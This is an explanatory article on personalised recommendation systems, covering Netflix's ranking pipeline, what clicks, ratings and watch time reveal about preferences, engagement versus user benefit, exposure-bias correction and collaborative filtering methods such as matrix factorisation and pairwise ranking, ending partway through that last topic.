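# Personalised recommendation systems, preference feedback and filter bubbles

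## What a recommendation system does

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as films, songs, web pages or posts, for a user from a catalogue too large to browse. The user is whoever uses the account, which may be several people on a family television. A recommendation is an item that the software shows a user because it predicts the user will want it. Most large systems also personalise their selections using data about each user, so two people who open the same service at the same moment see different pages.

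Recommendation systems are needed because catalogues hold more titles than people are willing to look through. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) puts the Netflix catalogue in the United States at about 7,000 films and series. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two people who worked on the system, reports that a typical member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles and perhaps three in detail. In practice, the system therefore determines which 20 or so of the 7,000 titles a member is likely to consider at one sitting.

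### One visit to a streaming homepage

When somebody opens Netflix on a television on a Friday evening, the company's servers receive the request along with the type of device, the time and the day of the week. The servers look up what the account has played, saved and abandoned, and then have to build a page while the viewer waits.

The standard design narrows the catalogue in stages. The first stage, candidate generation, cuts it down to a couple of hundred titles. *A Privacy Preserving System for Movie Recommendations Using Federated Learning* (2023) explains that a catalogue may hold millions of items, too many for a slower, more accurate model to score in time, so a fast, crude model goes first. One common method gives each user and each item an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar ones close together, and keeps the items close enough to the user. *A Comprehensive Review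 on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) describes this stage as putting recall before precision. It may let through films that don't interest the viewer, because a later stage can remove them but cannot recover a film that the first stage missed.

The next stage is ranking, which orders the items by a score that predicts how well the user will respond to each one. The ranking model is slower than the first model and uses more information, which is practical because it scores only two hundred titles. An optional last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the order using hand-written rules.

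In 2015 Netflix's main ranker ordered the whole catalogue for each member, which was feasible because the catalogue held only a few thousand titles. Laying out the homepage was harder, because it is a grid of themed rows such as Suspenseful Movies or Because You Watched. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt counted about 40 rows on a typical page, with up to 75 videos in each, and tens of thousands of possible rows to choose from. Before 2015, every member's homepage followed the same template, which set the kind of row in each position. An algorithm then replaced the template, choosing and ordering the rows for each member for both relevance and variety, while separate rankers ordered the titles within each row. A comedy row may still hold only comedies, and the company can pin a row to a fixed place.

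A title's position on the page greatly affects how much engagement it gets. Zielnicki and colleagues note that most users engage with the top-left block of five rows by five titles, and that the top-left ten by ten accounts for the vast majority of engagement with recommendations. Hardly anyone will see a title in the thirtieth row.

Our viewer scrolls past a drama, gives up on a thriller after ten minutes and plays four episodes of a Korean series. The service logs all of this, including the titles that it displayed and the viewer ignored. *GenPage* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a recent Netflix system trains on such logs. A reward formula scores every displayed title. A series that somebody binges in one night gets a high score, ten minutes of a film gets a lower one, and a title that the viewer abandons gets a negative one. The system builds the homepage a few rows at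 a time, so the viewer's first choices of the evening affect the rows further down. Engineers also update the model each day on the latest day's data, mixed with a sample of older data to preserve what it learned earlier.

This closes a feedback loop, the cycle in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next recommendations. The log mostly records how people responded to what the system chose to show them. About the titles it never showed them, it has much less to offer. Netflix offsets this a little by routinely randomising parts of the homepage in order to learn what people like, according to Mitchum (2026), in *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*

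Netflix decides which version of a page is better by running A/B tests, experiments that randomly assign some members to a new version of the software and others to the old one. The company cares most about whether members keep paying, but so many already do that a change in the software rarely affects retention enough to detect. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt calculated that if half of the members in a test stayed, each group would need roughly two million members to detect a difference of a tenth of a percentage point. Netflix therefore uses engagement, the amount of measured use such as plays, clicks or hours, as a proxy for satisfaction. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt found that gains in viewing time coincided with gains in retention, and they trusted the tests over anyone's judgement. One test compared two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. People tended to prefer the list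 that included the original British version, but the other list, which leaned more heavily on popular titles, did better in the test.

Viewing hours are still a rough proxy, and Netflix has become more careful about them. In its July letter to shareholders, Netflix (2026) wrote that "not all hours are equal" and that the quality and variety of viewing matter as well as the quantity.

### The same steps in search engines and social feeds

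A search engine goes through much the same stages, except that the user supplies a query. For candidate generation, the engine retrieves pages that match the words in the query. It then ranks them with the best match first, and can use clicks on the results as feedback for later rankings. Because the query gives so much information about what the user wants, the engine has less need to guess from past behaviour.

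Gomez-Uribe and Hunt concluded that even search can become a recommendation problem. A Netflix member who types "fren" with a remote control may want the film *Frenemies* or French films, and the software has to guess which. A member who searches for *The Usual Suspects* when Netflix does not carry it gets a row of substitutes.

A social feed recommends posts without the user searching for anything, and the posts available change constantly. Facebook's Feed, the list of posts on a user's home page, draws on what Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) calls "trillions of eligible posts". Many are only hours old, so there is little record of who liked them. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. A streaming service has the same problem whenever it adds a new title, but it can use the synopsis, cast and genre until viewing data accumulate. A feed has the problem all the time, and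 showing new posts is part of the service it offers. Meta's *2026: AI Drives Performance* (2026) reported that Facebook was showing over 25 per cent more Reels (short videos) on the day they were posted than it had in the third quarter of 2025.

### From office mail to sequence models

The idea of using other people's reactions as a filter predates widespread use of the web. In 1992 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory built Tapestry, an experimental mail system for staff who were receiving more electronic documents than they could handle. *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry* (Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues, 1992) defined collaborative filtering as people helping one another to filter by recording their reactions to what they read. A Tapestry user could ask for every document in a busy newsgroup that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied to, on the assumption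 that those three replied only to the interesting ones. This required the user to know whose taste to trust.

GroupLens removed that requirement two years later. Readers no longer needed to know the people whose opinions they relied on, and those people could use pseudonyms. The system worked on Usenet, a worldwide collection of more than 8,000 discussion groups, and asked readers to rate articles from 1 to 5. It then predicted a reader's score for a new article mainly from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) called this idea "deceptively simple" in *GroupLens*, and much of the field still builds on it.

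Most systems still relied on star ratings for another decade, and Netflix, then a DVD-by-post business, made them famous. On 2 October 2006 it offered a million dollars to anyone who could beat its rating predictor, Cinematch, by at least 10 per cent. As Sill recounts in *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, entrants could download more than 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers of 17,770 films and series. Entries were judged by root-mean-square error, roughly the typical gap in stars between the predicted rating and the customer's actual one. Cinematch scored 0.9525 and the prize required 0.8572. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) notes that Cinematch itself was only about 9.5 per cent better than predicting each film's average rating for everybody. More than 50,000 people took part, and a team of computer scientists won in 2009 with an adaptation of matrix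 factorisation, a technique that represents each customer and each film as a short list of numbers.

By then the problem the prize had posed was becoming less important. When Netflix sent DVDs by post, a star rating was its main sign that a customer had watched the disc at all. With streaming, the company could see what people watched, when, on which device, how intensely, and what they passed over. Ratings are explicit feedback, judgements that people give deliberately. Viewing records are implicit feedback, behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference. Tapestry had already used replies in this way, and GroupLens had recorded how many seconds people spent on an article, though it did nothing with the number, but streaming produced much more of this data. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote in 2015 that the days of stars and DVDs had "long passed".

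Neural networks now do much of the work, and the current generation treats a person's history as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. GenPage, for example, encodes each past action in four symbols (which title, what the user did, how long ago, for how long) and feeds them to a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The transformer then generates the homepage row by row and title by title. In a test against the multi-stage system it was meant to replace, GenPage raised the company's main engagement measure by 0.24 per cent, which Wang and colleagues rank among the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. It also cut the time needed to serve a page by a fifth. In that test, GenPage still chose from rows and titles that the existing system had shortlisted.

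One of their side results suggests that better data about a person still improves recommendations more than a bigger model does. Making the model about seven and a half times larger reduced its prediction loss by roughly 1.3 per cent, while richer information about the user and the request reduced it by around 6.9 per cent. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from separate series of experiments. Netflix is also trying models that read the history as ordinary text. *GenRec* (2026) describes a ranker made by further training a large language model on the catalogue and on members' behaviour, with its output restricted to titles that Netflix carries.

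### How much people consume through recommendations

The best-known figure is that recommendations account for about 80 per cent of viewing on Netflix. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) still uses this figure, applying it to the first half of 2026, when members watched more than 97 billion hours by Netflix's own count. Recommendations would then account for about 78 billion hours of viewing in six months, by an audience that the company puts at close to a billion people.

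The hours are new, but the percentage dates from 2015, when Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommender "influences choice for about 80% of hours streamed" and that search supplied the other 20 per cent. They also said that members discovered two of every three hours on the homepage. Both numbers are Netflix's own, and the 80 per cent seems generous. A split between recommendations and search has no separate category for viewers who simply carry on with a series, and the 2015 article treats the Continue Watching row as a product of the recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues, some of whom work at Netflix, don't count that row as recommendations.

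The 80 per cent figure is also much larger than the estimated loss of viewing without personalisation. Zielnicki and colleagues built a statistical model of viewers' choices from the records of two million users and checked it against an experiment that changed what people saw. They estimate that engagement would fall by 16 per cent if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12 per cent if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4 per cent if it went back to matrix factorisation. These are large effects for a business, but they are limited because people who like a programme will often find it another way or settle for something else.

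Meta reports that recommended posts from sources the user had no connection to made up 36.6 per cent of views in Facebook's American Feed in the second quarter of 2026, down from 39.0 per cent in the first quarter. Posts from friends, groups and followed pages made up 49.6 per cent. These figures exclude advertisements and everything outside Feed. The 36.6 per cent figure also understates the reach of the ranking software, which also ranks friends' posts.

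A recommendation system that learns from past choices will tend to offer more of the same. People choose from what they are shown, and the system then learns from those choices, so each round could narrow a person's selection, then their habits, and eventually their tastes or beliefs. Resnick and colleagues asked as early as 1994 whether the "global village" would break up into isolated tribes, and in 2011 the activist Eli Pariser gave this fear the name it still has, the filter bubble. Engineers also recognised the mechanism, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that Netflix had "a strong positive feedback loop" which most of their statistical models ignored. But any step in the argument may fail. A person can see a narrower selection and still watch as widely as before, or fall into narrower habits for a year without any change in what they like.

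## What clicks, ratings and watch time reveal about preferences

A recommender system infers what people like from a log of what they did, such as clicks and watch time, and a much smaller set of explicit responses, such as ratings. Its designers have to decide how much each entry counts. A bad decision is hard to notice afterwards because people choose among the recommendations that result from it, so their choices seem to confirm it.

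### What each kind of feedback measures

A star rating is a person's judgement of something they have already tried. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, write a rating as the sum of four parts:

$$y_{im} = q_m + \mu_i + \tau_{im} + \varepsilon_{im}$$

Here $y_{im}$ is person *i*'s rating of film *m*, $q_m$ is the film's general appeal, $\mu_i$ is the person's tendency to give high ratings, $\tau_{im}$ is the match between this person and this film, and $\varepsilon_{im}$ is noise from the occasion, such as the person's mood, the company, or the difficulty of rating an experience with a number. Personalisation depends on the match, but a rating combines it with the other three terms. People give the same film different ratings on different occasions, and a predicted score displayed beside a film shifts their rating towards that score. They also mostly rate films they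 chose to watch because they expected to like them, so their ratings provide little information about the films they avoided.

Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up or down in 2017 (Samuelson, *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, 2017). Choosing a thumb takes less thought than choosing among five stars, but a single thumbs up doesn't distinguish a film somebody liked from one they loved. Netflix now has a double thumbs up too. Thumbs also come from a selected group of viewers. Aridor and colleagues mention that the prompt for a thumb appears only if a play lasts long enough, so people who stop watching early get less encouragement to rate.

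All explicit feedback is scarce. MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site run by a research laboratory at the University of Minnesota, showed a question about a particular film on its homepage about three million times in 2023 and 2024. Members ignored 98.8 per cent of these prompts. Few people answer surveys either, although surveys can cover things that no log contains, such as whether somebody regrets how they spent the last hour. In a written request ("something short and funny, nothing violent"), people can express a wish they have never acted on. But the request usually applies to one evening, and people leave out much of what they care about.

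Clicks and plays are plentiful, but a click mainly records how attractive an item looked beforehand. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) warns that optimising too heavily for clicks will lead a system to promote clickbait. Viewing time adds information about what happened after the click, but it is difficult to compare across items. Netflix once counted two minutes of anything as a view in its public statistics, and BGR's *Why Netflix Used The 2-Minute Rule For Tracking User Habits* recounts the criticism that followed. Two minutes is 13 per cent of a 15-minute episode and under 2 per cent of a 132-minute film. Netflix is more selective when training *GenRec*, its language-model ranker. It leaves very short plays and stray clicks out of a member's history, keeps long plays and thumbs up in full, and condenses binges.

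Skips are even harder to interpret. A viewer who passes over a thriller may dislike thrillers, may have already seen it, or may never have looked at that part of the screen. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses the term position bias for the extra attention that items at the top of a page receive. When several people share an account, the person who skipped the thriller may not be the person now watching.

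Some people know that the system records their behaviour, and they adjust it to influence what they are shown. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, therefore distinguishes between intentional and unintentional implicit feedback. For example, someone might let a cookery video run to the end in the hope of getting more cookery videos. In the log, they look the same as someone who was simply enjoying the video.

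### Attention, enjoyment and endorsement

Even a clean signal may measure the wrong thing. An item can hold a person's attention, give them enjoyment, or be something they endorse, meaning that they would choose it again after thinking calmly about how they want to spend their time. A viewer may watch clips of strangers arguing for forty minutes without much pleasure, enjoy a silly game show without regret, or be glad to have finished a documentary that was hard going. Viewing time is closest to attention, a rating is closest to enjoyment, and a survey question about what people want to see in future is closest to endorsement.

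Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report. One way to measure the gap between the two is to collect both from the same person. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a survey in which young adults scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts while researchers recorded which ones they engaged with. The participants also divided a budget of coins among types of content according to how much of each they wanted. The researchers defined a gap as engaging with low-quality news after giving that category one coin or none. This definition leaves out people who spend their coins on serious news and then scroll past it.

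### How more use can bring less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how a company that wants to please its users can still make them worse off. They compare the company to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills the bowl, concluding that the guest loves crisps, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

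In a model by Kleinberg and his co-authors, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one account. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, called the moreishness of the content. If it does, the person carries on without thinking; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. The reflective self alone decides whether to open the app, and it foresees how the impulsive self will behave.

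A visit then has two stretches. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the impulsive self keeps the person there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which cost *W* each and bring the reflective self nothing. The expected benefit *S* and the expected length of the visit *T* are therefore:

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

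If the expected benefit would be negative, the person stays away and both quantities are zero. To see what this implies, set *W* at 1, *v* at 1.5 and *q* at 0.8, and let the company make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness *p* | Items per visit | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises while the benefit falls, until the person abruptly quits. Suppose instead that the company leaves *p* at zero and makes the content interesting for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to about 0.83. Visits again grow from five items to six, but the benefit rises from 2.5 to 3. A company that looks only at the length of visits sees the same improvement in both cases.

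Moreish content is not always harmful. Content that appeals to impulse may also be more valuable to the reflective self, in which case use and benefit rise together up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. When the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

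They recommend using surveys to find out which situation a company is in. Surveys get too few answers to rank every item, but may get enough to check whether changes that raise engagement also raise reported satisfaction. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the company could help people stop sooner.

The model is theoretical, and its definition of benefit is open to dispute. It counts only what the reflective self gains and gives no value to any pleasure the impulsive self takes in the extra items. That seems right for somebody who regrets the evening, but it is less convincing for somebody who enjoys comedies while looking down on them.

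### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) looked for this kind of mismatch on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked timeline, hiding the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

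People choose whom to follow, so those who follow angry accounts are partly responsible for their angry feeds. Comparing the ranked feed with newest-first tweets shows what the ranking added. The differences below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores varied among the newest-first tweets.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
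| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, but people said they did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the ranking's choices, so engagement was a weak guide to what they wanted, and misleading mainly in politics. Readers also reported feeling a little happier with the ranked tweets, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

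The researchers then built a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and readers felt better. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in Twitter's ranking. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets cut hostility sharply without showing people more tweets from their own side.

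The third feed is only a rough guide to what a platform could do with millions of tweets, because it was drawn from just twenty, half of them picked for engagement. Milli and colleagues point out that people might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if there were any to show. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and the study captured each feed at a single moment. The study still gives good evidence that engagement ranking departed from what these users said they wanted, and that following their stated wishes would have had the drawback of showing them fewer tweets from opponents.

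### How far to trust what people say

People are often wrong about what they will enjoy. Chen and colleagues review psychological studies in which people misjudged how their liking for something would change with repetition and overestimated how strongly they would react to events. In one experiment, hearing how a stranger had found an event helped people predict their own enjoyment better than details of the event did. Collaborative filtering similarly uses other people's responses to predict what a person will like.

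Chen and colleagues tested this directly with the MovieLens prompts. Members guessed how they would rate films they said they had not seen, and 277 of them later rated some of those films, giving 551 guesses made at least a day before the actual rating. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding a member's guess to all the machine predictions reduced the average squared error by 26 per cent.

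So people do know something about their tastes that their history does not contain, perhaps that the trailer didn't interest them. But their advantage is limited. In predicting which of two films a member would later rate higher, members got 72 per cent of pairs right and the trained recommenders got 64 to 67 per cent, a gap that may be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as members or better.

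Only about 2 per cent of the guesses led to a usable rating, and the test covers only films that people went on to rate. It also compares one statement, the predicted rating, with another, the later rating. A member who correctly predicts giving a film four stars has shown that they know their own opinions of films, but not that they know what would be good for them to watch on a particular night. Stated preferences seem reliable enough to correct behavioural data, but too sparse and fallible to replace them.

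### Correcting for what people never saw

Logs of clicks, ratings and watch time mainly cover items the system showed, and the resulting distortion is called exposure bias. Suppose a service shows comedies 900 times and people play them 450 times, while it shows documentaries 100 times and people play them 50 times. Comedies get nine times as many plays, yet people played each genre half the times it was shown. A system trained on the play counts would show even more comedies and so record even more plays for them.

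The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting. An item's propensity is the probability that the system showed it, and the method gives more weight to plays of items that had little chance of appearing. *Recommendations as Treatments* is an early application to recommender systems: *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) handles a recommendation much as a medical statistician handles a drug that doctors gave to some patients and not to others. In the notation of *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025), with *N* for the number of records in the log, the estimate is:

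$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(u,i)} \frac{\pi(i \mid u)}{b_{ui}}\, r_{ui}$$

For each record, $r_{ui}$ is 1 if user *u* played item *i* and 0 otherwise, $b_{ui}$ is the propensity under the old system, and $\pi(i \mid u)$ is the probability that a proposed new system would show *i* to *u*. $\hat{R}$ estimates how often people would play what the new system showed them.

In the example, the propensities are 0.9 for comedies and 0.1 for documentaries. An evaluation of a new system that shows both genres equally often gives each comedy play a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each documentary play a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 450 comedy plays then count as 250, and so do the 50 documentary plays. The total is 500 plays in 1,000 recommendations, which is the correct rate of one half.

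The method becomes unreliable when an item is almost never shown. Suppose the service also has silent films, which make up one in a thousand recommendations on average and which people would again play half the time. To estimate the play rate for a system that shows only silent films, the method gives each play a weight of 1,000. In a log of 1,000 recommendations, one showing and one play would give an estimate of 100 per cent, one showing without a play would give zero, and two plays would give an impossible 200 per cent. The typical chance error is about 71 percentage points, compared with 7 for documentaries. The method cannot estimate the play rate for films that the service never shows, because the log contains no data on them.

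Engineers often respond by clipping, which sets a minimum value for the propensities. A minimum of 0.01 would cap the weight of a silent-film play at 100, but the estimated play rate would then average 5 per cent when the true rate is 50 per cent. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) describes an alternative, doubly robust estimation, which combines the weights with a model's predictions of the missing responses. The estimate is unbiased if either the propensities or the predictions are correct.

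Propensities are often guesses. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that researchers commonly use a simple formula to derive them from how often people interact with an item. That formula cannot distinguish a film that the system did not show from one that people saw and disliked. A company can make better estimates because it can log what it displayed. In Scale Events' account of Netflix's "propensity correction", the model predicts both what the system would have shown a member and what the member might watch. Netflix also randomises parts of its homepage, so it knows the propensities there exactly.

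Even perfect weights correct only for the bias from who saw what. The corrected counts still measure plays, which may not match what people prefer.

### Building a reward for long-term satisfaction

Companies therefore combine several signals into a reward formula, as Netflix does for GenPage. Netflix cares most about retention, but cancellations come long after the recommendations that contributed to them, and nobody can say which of a hundred titles was responsible. Pan and colleagues call it impractical to optimise for retention alone and use a proxy reward, a formula that takes in the member's responses to one title:

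$$r(\text{user}, \text{item}) = f(\text{play}, \text{complete}, \text{thumb})$$

The engineers refine the reward formula in rounds. In each round, they hypothesise which behaviour indicates satisfaction, write that into the formula, train a new system on it, and run an A/B test to see whether members are better off by the company's long-term measures.

Much of the relevant behaviour comes late. A Netflix member may watch a few minutes of a series on the first day and take weeks to finish it, and many members never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If Netflix waited for all this feedback, its system would be out of date and especially poor at recommending new titles. A separate model therefore predicts the missing responses from those already logged, and the reward formula uses the predictions in their place.

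*GenRec* weights each play by its reward in training, so plays with higher rewards count for more. The reward models favour plays after which members tend to come back, explore more of the catalogue or keep watching over time. *GenRec*'s developers say that without these weights, the ranker might favour binge-watching over discovery. Other rewards serve the company's own aims, such as drawing some attention to games and podcasts as well as films, so a high reward does not purely reflect the member's satisfaction.

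Other companies have found links between early behaviour and later use. *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* reports on a platform with billions of users. Among people who started out visiting equally often, certain patterns of behaviour, including consuming a wider variety of content, predicted who would be visiting more often five months later. In a test on a podcast recommender, *Impatient Bandits* (2025) found that rewarding predicted long-term listening raised the number of active days per recommendation displayed, counted over the next 60 days, by 7 per cent. Listeners discovered slightly fewer new shows per recommendation, so a test that measured only immediate discoveries would have rejected the change.

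A more accurate model can give members worse results if the reward it predicts is slightly wrong. Pan and colleagues often find that a new model predicts the reward better on past data but brings no gain, or a loss, when real members use it. They then adjust the reward until the better model also produces better results for members.

The signals inside a reward can also move in opposite directions. Aridor and colleagues compared 60 days of improvements to Netflix's recommendations with a version frozen at the start. The improvements included new weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs. Members with the improved system gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs up, but to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. The most likely explanation is that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they cared less about. That counts as progress if the reward adds up good experiences, but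 not if it averages them across titles.

Retention is arguably a better measure than viewing time of what people endorse. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to come back, while the impulsive self can prolong a visit once it has begun. But a person in that model returns as long as the expected benefit is above zero, however small. In the earlier example, a member who gets a benefit of 0.2 from each visit returns just as reliably as one who gets 2.5, and watches more.

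## How a system learns a person's taste from feedback

Once a company has decided which responses count as success, its software has to estimate how each user would respond to items they haven't tried. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and nearly all the cells are empty. Content-based methods fill the gaps using descriptions of the items, such as genre and cast. Collaborative filtering uses what other people watched or rated. It is generally more accurate, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) note in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, but it suffers more from the cold-start problem.

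### Neighbourhood methods

GroupLens compared readers with one another. Later systems more often compared items. Two films count as similar if the same people tend to rate them alike, whatever the films are about. To predict how user *u* would rate film *i*, the software takes the *k* films most similar to *i* among those the user has already rated, and averages those ratings, giving more weight to closer matches:

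$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S^k(i;u)} s_{ij}\, r_{uj}}{\sum_{j \in S^k(i;u)} s_{ij}}$$

Here $S^k(i;u)$ is the set of *k* similar films, $r_{uj}$ is the user's rating of film *j*, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of films *i* and *j*, often a correlation between their ratings. If the user gave five stars to a film with a similarity of 0.8 and two stars to one with a similarity of 0.2, the prediction is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2, or 4.4 stars.

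Comparing items works better than comparing people when there are many users, and it is often more accurate. It also makes recommendations easy to explain, because a row headed "Because You Watched" can name a title the viewer remembers instead of strangers with similar taste. The method works poorly when there are few ratings. If nobody has rated both of two obscure films, the system can't use ratings to measure their similarity, even if exactly the same people would like both.

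### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation gets round this because the software can compare any user's list of numbers with any item's. The predicted score is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = x_u \cdot y_i = \sum_{f} x_{uf}\, y_{if}$$

Suppose there are only two numbers, and that the first happens to track humour and the second factual content. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.2) gives a comedy with the vector (0.8, 0.1) a score of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. A documentary at (0.1, 0.9) gets 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.27, so the comedy goes higher on the page. Real systems use dozens or hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for. The software starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are:

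$$\min_{x,y} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \left(r_{ui} - x_u \cdot y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \lVert y_i\rVert^2\right)$$

The squared term penalises errors on known ratings, and the term with λ penalises large numbers in the vectors. Without the λ term, the software could match somebody's three ratings perfectly with extreme values that predict their fourth rating badly. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) concluded from the Netflix Prize that matrix factorisation beats classic neighbourhood methods.

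That loss skips the empty cells, which is reasonable for ratings because people give low ones as well as high ones. Viewing records, however, contain only things people chose to watch. A system trained on the filled cells alone could fit them perfectly by predicting that everybody likes everything, so training has to use the empty cells too. But an empty cell may only mean that the person had never heard of the programme.

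Hu and his co-authors dealt with this by splitting each cell into a preference and a confidence. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the user watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence $c_{ui}$ depends on $r_{ui}$, the number of times the user watched it:

$$c_{ui} = 1 + 40\,r_{ui}$$

$$\min_{x,y} \sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\left(p_{ui} - x_u \cdot y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\sum_u \lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert y_i\rVert^2\right)$$

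An unwatched programme gets a weight of 1, half a viewing gets 21, one full viewing 41 and three viewings 121. Repeat viewing makes it less likely that the person watched by accident, but three viewings don't mean they like the programme three times as much as a favourite film they saw once.

"Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets" tests the method on four weeks of viewing from about 300,000 television set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes. The sum of errors has a term for every pairing of user and programme, about five billion in all, so the software minimises it in alternating steps. It fixes the programme vectors and solves exactly for each user's best vector, then fixes the user vectors and solves for the programmes. It repeats this about ten times.

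Because people fall asleep with the television on, the researchers gave less weight to later programmes in a row on the same channel. The third counted for half, and the fifth for almost nothing. Some set-top boxes also recorded the same programme for hours every day, so the researchers changed the formula to make confidence grow more slowly.

Each method then ranked all the programmes for each household, and the researchers checked how far down the list the programmes that the household watched the following week appeared. They left out programmes the household had already watched in the first four weeks, because those are easy to predict. They expressed each position as a percentage of the way down the list, so a lower figure is better, and a random order would average 50 per cent.

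| Method | Average position in the list |
|---|---|
| Most popular first | 16.5% |
| Matrix factorisation of viewing amounts | 13.4% |
| Neighbourhood method | 10.7% |
| Matrix factorisation of watched or not watched | 10.5% |
| The same with confidence weights | 8.6% |

All three versions of matrix factorisation here use 100 numbers per user, but they model the log differently. The version that treats viewing amounts as a measure of how much a user likes something does worse than the neighbourhood method, and the version with confidence weights does best of all.

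### Learning from pairs of items

In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) objected to filling empty cells with zeros. The unwatched items are the ones the system will have to rank later, and the zeros train the system to treat them all as equally bad. A model flexible enough to fit such data exactly would score every unwatched item zero and could not rank them.

Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, learns from pairs. If a person watched item *i* and did not watch item *j*, the software assumes that the person prefers *i*. It assumes nothing about two items the person watched, or two they didn't. The probability that user *u* prefers *i* to *j* depends on the gap between their scores:

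$$P(i >_u j) = \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives one half. The loss for a pair, in the form that *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) uses, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(\hat{x}_{ui} - \hat{x}_{uj})$$

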